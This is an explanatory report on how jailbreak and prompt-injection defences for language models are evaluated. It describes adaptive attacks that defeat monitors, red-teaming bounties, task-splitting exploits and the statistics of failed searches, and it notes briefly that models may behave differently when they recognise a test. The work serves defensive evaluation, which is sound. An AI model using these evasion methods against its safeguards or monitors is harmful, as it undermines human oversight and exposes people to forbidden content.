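*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of attack by how much compute they use. It fits each with a curve that rises and then levels off, and finds that attacks based on rewriting prompts are more efficient than those based on optimisation. Once an attack's curve levels off, extra compute helps it little, but a different attack may still succeed on the requests where it failed.

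Feng and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. ADV-LLM's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini was within one percentage point of the forecast. But its fitted curve implies it would need about 2 million attempts per request to match the success rate that random text changes reached in 1,000. A third attack, Jailbreak-R1, reached 99.97%, also in 1,000 attempts.

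## Why have defences that looked robust fallen to stronger attacks?

Most of these defences fell because their developers had tested them with fixed attacks or with searches not designed for them. The stronger attacks did not always need more computing power. They often combined several improvements, so the evidence that weak tests overstate robustness is much clearer than the evidence about which improvement mattered most.

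### Image defences and masked gradients

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of a leading conference that had no mathematical proof of robustness. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, the problem that misled CLEVER. Their gradients were missing, random or vanishingly small. The researchers approximated the missing gradients, averaged over the randomness, and rewrote the problem where gradients vanished. Six of the seven defences then kept at most 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%.

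They also listed five warning signs of masked gradients, such as random guessing that succeeds where a gradient attack fails. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so their absence is only weak evidence that a defence doesn't mask its gradients.

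The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs or tunes against the particular defence. But developers can still do this badly when they test their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on 13 defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. The researchers chose these defences as teaching examples, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often published defences fail.

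Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, come closer to such an estimate. They combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack, and counted an image as a failure if any of the four fooled the classifier. For 48 of 49 classifiers from recent papers, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for 8.

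Some defences held up well. One well-known classifier, trained on fresh attacks generated throughout training, fell only from 47% to 44%. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), models trained this way still withstand adaptive attacks, but the method works less well for larger models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack the model wasn't trained on.

### Twelve language-model defences

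In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are monitors, and two rely on a secret check.

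The attacks came from four families. The first was gradient-guided search. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the results of its earlier attempts. In the third, an evolutionary search, a language model kept revising the most promising attempts. The fourth was human red-teaming, through a contest in which more than 500 participants tried to break the system themselves for $20,000 in prizes.

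Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although most of the originally reported rates were near zero. For example, a fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions. The evolutionary search reached 96%.

The table shows how the four monitors performed when protecting an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios where it succeeded.

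| Monitor | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

An evaluator who used only the fixed attack would have reported that PIGuard stopped every attempt. PIGuard also resisted the search best of the four, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether this resistance would remain at a practical false-alarm rate.

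On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack was too weak to test any defence. It never succeeded even with no defence in place, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A monitor that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score on the fixed test. Running the attack on the unprotected system first would expose this problem, and this check takes much less work than the binarization test.

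Results on fixed prompts can be misleading even when nobody is searching for new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten monitors on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate monitor overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, but another monitor's accuracy dropped by only 6.5 points, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts or similar ones.

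Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not succeed against these in most of the scenarios. Their results therefore don't show that every defence fails. Defences of this kind work only for some tasks, but they don't depend on recognising an attack.

A successful attack does not show that the original paper reported a false number. A developer who reported a 2% success rate for a named set of attacks may have measured it accurately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which re-tests several defences, describes its results as a harder test rather than a correction.

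### What made the attacks stronger?

An attack can be stronger because it has a bigger budget, uses a better algorithm, is adapted to the defence, or draws on human insight. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, and they deliberately didn't restrict the attacker's computing power. Their main results therefore can't show what a bigger budget would achieve by itself, though some narrower comparisons are more informative.

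AutoAttack used about as much computation as the average original evaluation, so a bigger budget doesn't explain most of its extra successes. But a large budget can sometimes make up for a simpler algorithm. AutoAttack failed to improve on the original test for only one classifier. That test had used a standard gradient attack with 180 restarts, and its result differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.03 points.

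Giving the same search more queries may not help much either. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. They suspect that several searches in parallel would make better use of the extra queries than one long search.

A small change in the search algorithm can determine whether a defence looks robust. Croce and Hein attacked one classifier with two versions of the same gradient search, which differed mainly in the loss function they tried to increase. The classifier kept 89.5% accuracy under one version and 0.5% under the other. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that search algorithms written by AI agents succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests against an open safeguard model, while the best of 33 published algorithms succeeded on 47.5% with equal compute.

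The best attack algorithm against an unprotected system may also be a poor choice against a protected one. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones. In one test on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445 on a classifier trained to resist attacks. Ten attacks picked at random would have a median rank of about 288. This is an extreme case, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found much more stable rankings across language models. The result is still a good reason to compare several attacks again after hardening a monitor.

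**Adaptation.** Nasr and colleagues came closest to isolating this cause with MELON, one of the two defences with a secret check. On an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. The evolutionary search succeeded in 76% without knowledge of the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. Replacing a template with a search that used feedback added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the design added another 19. Although smaller, the second gain eliminated about four-fifths of the search's remaining failures.

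A simple adaptation can be enough. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers, another of the 12 defences, with only three changes to the attack used in the defence's original evaluation.

As the HotFlip results showed, training a defence against an attack can make that attack a weaker test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends testing such a defence both with attacks the developers held back from training and with new attacks tuned against the finished system.

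An attack's strength also depends on what information the attacker has. When attacking monitors, the evolutionary search received each monitor's confidence score as well as its decision. Most users of a real product would not see that score, and Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how much it helped the attack.

In the 29 scenarios that both human contestants and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This doesn't establish that people are much better attackers, because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Much of the human success comes from the number of tries, as it does when one attack is repeated. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time.

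Individual results were closer to the search's. The best person who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search. The other two who attempted all 29 did worse than the search. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from insight rather than effort.

The share of human submissions that succeeded is an even less reliable measure. For five of the six models that contestants attacked both with and without PromptGuard, this share was higher with it. Differences in who attempted each version, or in what they tried, are a more likely explanation than the monitor helping the attackers.

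### Red teams weaker than the model they test

A more capable attacker may succeed where a weaker one fails, even with the same method and number of attempts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair attacking the other. They used four attack methods that imitate human red teams and allowed up to 25 attempts per request. They also removed the attackers' safety training, because an attacker that refuses to take part would make the target look safer than it is.

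The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models were better attackers, and the attack success rate fell sharply once the target outscored the attacker. When the target was very far ahead, the rate never exceeded 20%.

To compare scores, they used the logit, which turns a share p into log(p/(1 − p)). The capability gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. Their median trend across targets is

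logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Panfilov and colleagues used this trend to forecast how well human red teams will do, assuming that a human scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the forecast for four targets.

| Target's score | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

All four rows assume typical safeguards for a model of that capability. A 2% result may therefore show only that the red team is weaker than the model. A team with a 2% chance of success on each of 50 requests has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding on none of them. An attacker as capable as the target would succeed on about 15 of the 50 on average.

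A developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger attacker to use, but it can at least use one of similar capability and report any gap between the two. Readers are then less likely to take a weak red team's failure as evidence of strong safeguards. The same trend means a test result can go out of date, because when a stronger open model appears, attackers can use it against systems that passed their tests months earlier.

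However, the capability gap leaves a lot unexplained. Four early Llama models were far more robust than expected from their scores, perhaps because of heavy safety training. The study covered only four attack methods, and better ones would shift the curve. Human red teams were also still effective in October 2025, since contestants succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues used to compare people with the search.

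*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. Davies, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), credits the safety gains to engineering effort. This may be compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' finding, because they gave language-model attackers 25 attempts, while AISI measures how long experts need to jailbreak leading models. Newer models also tend to be both more capable and better safeguarded, which makes the two effects hard to separate. It is therefore reasonable to distrust a weak attacker's failure, but not to assume that a capable model is hard to attack.

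Attackers may often be more capable than the monitors they target. Three of the four monitors that Nasr and colleagues tested were versions of BERT, a far less capable model than the one that ran the search. Panfilov and colleagues did not test separate monitors, so it is unclear whether their curve applies to monitors.

### Does the attacker have to be unlimited?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was to break. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome a defence in 24 hours, it shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption is.

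A developer could reply that few real attackers have a computing cluster, access to the monitor's scores, or an expert's patience. A monitor that makes attacks harder can prevent a lot of harm even if someone could eventually get past it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that monitors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Expert testing provides the best evidence for this reply. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. But for biological misuse, finding a jailbreak took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

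Seven hours of skilled work would deter most casual users, and it gives the operator more time to notice repeated flags and block an account. It would deter a determined group much less. A universal jailbreak also has to be found only once. If the finder publishes it, other people can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

The reply is therefore reasonable, but it defends a different claim, that the monitor takes a lot of effort to evade. Supporting that claim requires measuring the effort with an attacker who tries to minimise it, which a failed template attack can't do. Nasr and colleagues' query counts suggest that some defences add very little effort. PIGuard raised the median from 13 queries to 46, which an automated attacker could easily send unless the operator blocks accounts after a few flags. That median understates the effort because it leaves out failed searches,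 but the search still succeeded within 46 queries in at least a third of all scenarios.

The best attack for measuring how much computing time an attacker needs may also differ from the best one for finding the worst case. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked their attacks on handwritten digits with and without counting computing time. The two rankings were quite different for attacks that try to change as few pixels as possible, but very similar for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel.

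## How much confidence does a failed search justify?

A failed search multiplies the odds that an evading input exists by 1 minus the search's power, which is its probability of finding such an input if one exists. A weak search barely changes the odds, while a search with 90% power divides them by ten. Further searches lower the odds by a smaller factor if they tend to miss the same inputs as earlier ones.

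### Updating on a failed search

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that some version of a harmful message evades the monitor. The odds are the chance that an evading version exists divided by the chance that none does, so here they are 1. If one exists, a search with power q misses it with probability 1 − q. If none exists, the search is certain to find nothing. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

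new odds = old odds × (1 − q).

ARCA solved about 11% of the one-in-a-million cases in the test by Carlini and colleagues. If an attack with a power of 0.11 fails, the chance that an evading version exists falls from 50% to 47%. If an attack with a power of 0.9 fails, the chance falls from 50% to 9%.

| Chance before the search | After failure at power 0.11 | At power 0.5 | At power 0.9 | At power 0.99 |
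|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

For a broad claim about a language-model monitor, the bottom row is probably the most realistic. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, so an evaluator should be nearly sure that some evading input exists, and one failed search should lower that confidence only slightly. The update is more useful for a narrow claim, such as that no version of one message made with a fixed list of synonyms evades the monitor.

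### Zero failures in many trials

An evaluator who tests a random sample of harmful prompts can make a different kind of claim, about how often the monitor fails. If it misses each prompt independently with probability p, the chance of no misses in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Zero misses in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the miss rate. For n prompts with no misses, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients.

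The limit is not an estimate of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule can make side effects that nobody saw in trials look more common than they are.

A low limit also doesn't rule out failures. A monitor that misses one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts, but it would still miss about 1,000 of the next million.

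Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, separate the two claims by giving one probability that software has any fault and another that it fails if it has one. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a monitor has any failures, then sees 520 clean trials. If a faulty monitor would miss 1% of prompts, the chance that this one is faulty falls to 0.5%. The chance is still 37% if a faulty monitor would miss 0.1% of prompts, and 49% if it would miss 0.01%. Random testing is good at finding common failures but will probably miss rare ones.

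A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompt it sampled. Kaur points out that if all the failures lie among prompts the test almost never draws, the result puts no limit on the failure rate in real use.

It also assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance. A developer who patches each failure and restarts the count gets many chances to have a clean run by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however the developer decides when to stop testing. But the inputs must represent ordinary use, or differ from it in a known way, so the limit doesn't cover an attacker who picks inputs to cause failures.

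### Why attack success is the wrong measure

The update for a failed search compares a monitor that has an evading input with one that has none. In practice, an acceptable monitor may have a few that are very hard to find. Kaur therefore uses two rates: q1, the chance that a test procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If n independent runs all find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

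[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

This factor is called the likelihood ratio. With one run and q0 = 0, it is simply 1 − q1, as before.

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Procedure | Runs | q1 | q0 | Evidence from a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits |
| Fixed prompts | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 72.19 bits |
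| Adaptive campaign | 1 | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| Adaptive campaign | 5 | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits |

Both kinds of campaign succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One failure of the kind that rarely succeeds against acceptable models cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold, while five failures of the other kind cut them less than eightfold. If q0, the success rate against acceptable models, were also 90%, a failure would provide no evidence because it would be equally likely for either model. An attack success rate on unsafe models gives only q1, so a reader can't tell from it how much evidence a failure provides.

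Five failures in five attempts should also make the evaluator suspect a bug in the attack. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 85% of the time against an acceptable one, all five attempts would fail in about 1 in 100,000 tests of the unsafe model and 8 in 100,000 tests of the acceptable one. A bug is a much more likely explanation than chance in either case.

Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget its "evidential ceiling". For a run of fixed prompts that finds no failures, the ceiling falls as failures become rarer. Suppose an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model fails on less than about 0.0014% of prompts, a clean run of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe. If it fails on 0.1% of prompts, it would take a clean run of about 4,400 to match the evidence from one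 unsuccessful attack campaign that had a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. A procedure that better distinguishes the two may therefore be more useful than a longer list of prompts.

A single failure refutes a worst-case claim, but it can support a claim about failure rates if more failures were expected. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts. Seeing only one failure is then 2.77 bits of evidence that the tested model is acceptable.

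### What counts as one trial

An expert who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one trial. The prompts are not independent, and q1 is the chance that the whole campaign succeeds. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

Suppose five campaigns of 100 queries each all fail. An evaluator who counts each query as a trial would report an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate. For a persistent attacker, the relevant figure is the chance that the next campaign succeeds, and five failed campaigns give an upper limit of 45% on that. Kaur considers counting queries instead of campaigns the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour.

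Smaller differences in the unit also change the upper limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same result as 0 events in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, and as 0 in 54 finer units, which gives 5.4%.

Fixed prompts can also depend on each other, because test writers often produce many from one template. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

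1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 520 by 1.9 leaves an effective sample of about 274, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to 1.1%. This is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, puts the limit at about 0.8%.

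In the extreme case where every test has the same outcome as the one before, any number of clean tests provides only as much evidence as one. This follows from the model used in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022).

A limit on an attacker's chance of success in one attempt must also be converted into a limit over many attempts, and the conversion depends on how much progress the attacker loses after each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task and has failed all ten tests at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress,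 the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. Similarly, an operator who blocks accounts after a flag may get more protection from the same monitor if the block forces attackers to start again.

### How much evidence do the stakes require?

The required evidence depends on the cost of being wrong. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost when

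P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(acceptable),

which means that the odds of the system being unsafe must be at most 1/L. The odds after testing are the prior odds O0 times the likelihood ratio. Kaur therefore sets the largest acceptable likelihood ratio at

τ = 1/(L × O0).

If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. If "unsafe" means that an evading input exists, then q0 = 0, and the evaluator needs either one failed search with 99% power or enough independent failed campaigns to bring (1 − q)^n down to 0.01.

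| Prior chance of an evading input | L | τ | Campaigns needed at power 0.9 | At power 0.5 | At power 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 7 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.0011 | 3 | 10 | 59 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.0001 | 4 | 14 | 79 |

If a campaign with power 0.9 also succeeds against 10% of acceptable systems, meeting a τ of 0.01 takes three campaigns instead of two. If it succeeds against 85% of them, meeting the same τ takes 12 campaigns, and an acceptable system would almost never survive all 12.

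Tests that use fixed prompts need far larger samples. Assuming that acceptable systems fail half as often as unsafe ones, Kaur calculates that reaching a τ of 0.01 takes 915 prompts without a failure if unsafe systems fail on 1% of prompts, 9,204 if they fail on 0.1%, and 92,097 if they fail on 0.01%.

It is hard to show that a single search has 99% power. The rule of three applies here too, with missed planted failures in place of missed prompts. To show with 95% confidence that its power is at least 99%, an attack must find all 299 of 299 planted failures. Showing at least 90% power takes only 29. Several campaigns of moderate power may therefore be easier to justify than one that is nearly perfect, but combining them works only if they are independent.

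### The choice of prior

In the table, raising the prior from 50% to 99% doubles the number of campaigns needed, so two evaluators who agree on everything about the attack can still disagree about a release.

Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid this problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different neutral priors can lead to conflicting recommendations when no event has occurred. After 520 clean trials, the expected failure rate is 0.19% under a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, and 0.10% under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. Both priors assign zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean trials could persuade someone using either one that a monitor never fails.

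The article recommends using all the available information because "it is better to be candid than conservative". For a monitor, that information includes how often stronger attacks have defeated similar monitors. An evaluator can also state the result for several priors, or publish the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors.

### When the measured power is wrong

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when a search has much less power than people assume. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used the failed searches to update a map of where the wreck might be. They multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there, then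 rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

One earlier search had listened for the plane's two underwater beacons. Stone and colleagues estimated that it had a 77% chance of detecting them within range, after allowing for damage in the crash. The wreck was later found in an area that this search had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had apparently failed, so the search's actual chance of detecting them was close to zero. The team had also made a map that assumed the beacons were silent, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map.

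An attack that finds planted failures may be just as ineffective against the real monitor. Evaluators can include this possibility in the calculation, as Stone and colleagues did for an earlier search of the sea surface by giving it a 70% chance of having been ineffective. Suppose an attack has 90% power on planted failures, but the evaluator sees a 20% chance that it doesn't work on the real monitor at all. The chance that it misses an existing evading input is then

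0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

From even odds, a failed search leaves a 22% chance that an evading input exists, instead of 9%.

### Shared blind spots

More campaigns don't remove this doubt if the same flaw would defeat them all. After n failed campaigns of this kind, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1^n, which never falls below 0.2. An evaluator who starts from even odds therefore can't get the chance of an evading input below about 17%. To reach a τ of 0.01, the evaluator must be at least 99% sure that the campaigns don't share such a flaw.

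Failed searches by different teams are not necessarily independent evidence of robustness. If every team uses greedy search on the combined score of a two-detector monitor, they will all miss a pair of changes that evades the monitor when neither change improves the score on its own.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find a similar limit for safety-critical software. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a program has no faults but sees a 10% chance that test results are positively correlated. The assessor can't justify more than about 87.5% confidence that the failure rate is below a small target, however many tests the program passes.

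If the assessor is confident that the failure rate is low but not that it is zero, more clean tests can eventually reduce the justified confidence, because a very long clean record starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the scoring missed failures.

An evaluator can correctly combine campaigns that aren't independent. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a general rule for repeated testing and repair. The rule multiplies together the chances that each round misses a flaw, with each chance conditional on all earlier rounds having missed it.

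An evaluator can estimate these chances from planted failures. Suppose one attack finds 180 of 200, and a rerun with a new random seed finds 4 of the remaining 20. If both fail on the real monitor, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Treating the runs as independent would have given 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Replacing the rerun with a different attack that finds 12 of those 20 would lower the ratio to 0.04, even if that attack has lower power overall. The best attack to run next is therefore the one that finds the most failures the earlier attacks missed.

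### Systems that recognise a test

If a model behaves more cautiously whenever it recognises a test, any search campaign could miss failures that occur in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently as a result.

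Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In studies summarised by *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adjusting a model's internal sense of being tested can shift its safety-related behaviour, but adding or removing written remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. An outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

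None of this work measured monitors. A small classifier that only scores text is unlikely to behave strategically, but a language-model monitor might. A probe could also be affected if it reads the activations of a model that detects that it is being tested.

Power measured on a reference model that doesn't change its behaviour would be too high for a target that does. Kaur adds that if a model adopts one cautious policy whenever it detects a test, evidence from separate campaigns no longer accumulates. Every campaign tests the same policy, so together they can't reveal more about the model's safety than that policy does.

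## How much search effort stands behind published safety claims?

The most detailed disclosures report thousands of hours of human attacks and hundreds of thousands of queries, but not how likely that effort was to expose a weakness. In one case, outside experts found universal jailbreaks after a large search had found none. Many other disclosures leave out even the number of tests or failures.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

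Sharma and colleagues ran their 2025 test as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 actively took part. Participants had to find one universal jailbreak that made the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000. They knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

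The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

If each participant counts as one trial, zero successes in 183 trials gives a 95% upper limit of 1.6% on the chance that another similar person would succeed. If the chance were 1.6% per person, 100 more people would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success.

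In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demo had ended on day five, Anthropic would have had a null result from hundreds of people.

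The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. The number of failures depends on the criterion. Anthropic counted one universal jailbreak and one borderline case, but there were four failures if the criterion is only getting the eight answers.

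### Four versions of the classifier

A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports both attack hours and a low refusal rate for the same system, which the earlier disclosure did not. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four designs. The last-generation system checks requests and answers separately, while the exchange classifier reads each answer together with its request. The two-stage cascade sends only suspicious exchanges to its larger classifier, and the production-grade system uses a probe for the first stage.

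A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that answers more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
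| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The paper ranks the production-grade system most robust because it had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per query. But one vulnerability is too few to support a ranking. If the production-grade and last-generation systems were equally weak, the production-grade system would still do this well about 15% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage cascade, it would do this well about half the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

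The test also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. Queries no longer used up participants' credits. Higher rewards and examples probably made the attackers more effective, but free queries may have encouraged them to send more weak attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the classifier were no better.

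Bounty participants sent the cascade 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty had missed existing weaknesses. The production-grade system passed a similar bounty with about a third as many queries, and the paper reports no result from outside experts against it.

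### What a 2026 system card adds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes several smaller searches for ways to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has since released a newer version, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

One of these searches uses an automated attacker, a language model without safety training. It can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model, see when the safeguards block it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. Anthropic ran this attacker eight times on each of four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Using the same attacker on several models is a useful step towards a positive control.

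The table compares the effort behind these searches with the earlier ones. A dash means that the account of the test gives no figure.

| Test | People | Hours | Queries | Duration or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bounty | 183 | 4,720 | – | Two months |
| 2025 public demo | 339 | 3,700 | Over 300,000 | Seven days |
| Production-grade classifier | – | 1,736 | 198,000 | – |
| Fable 5.1, automated attacker | None | – | – | 400 calls |
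| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | – | 74 | Over 6,500 | – |
| Fable 5.1, 10a Labs | – | – | Over 6,700 | – |

Two outside testing companies, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, did not get a usable attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, Trajectory's testers obtained a working exploit by splitting a task into requests that the policy allows and getting a weaker model to supply the critical parts. Anthropic doesn't treat these sessions as breaches, and expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. If the test counted any working exploit as a success, there would be four successes.

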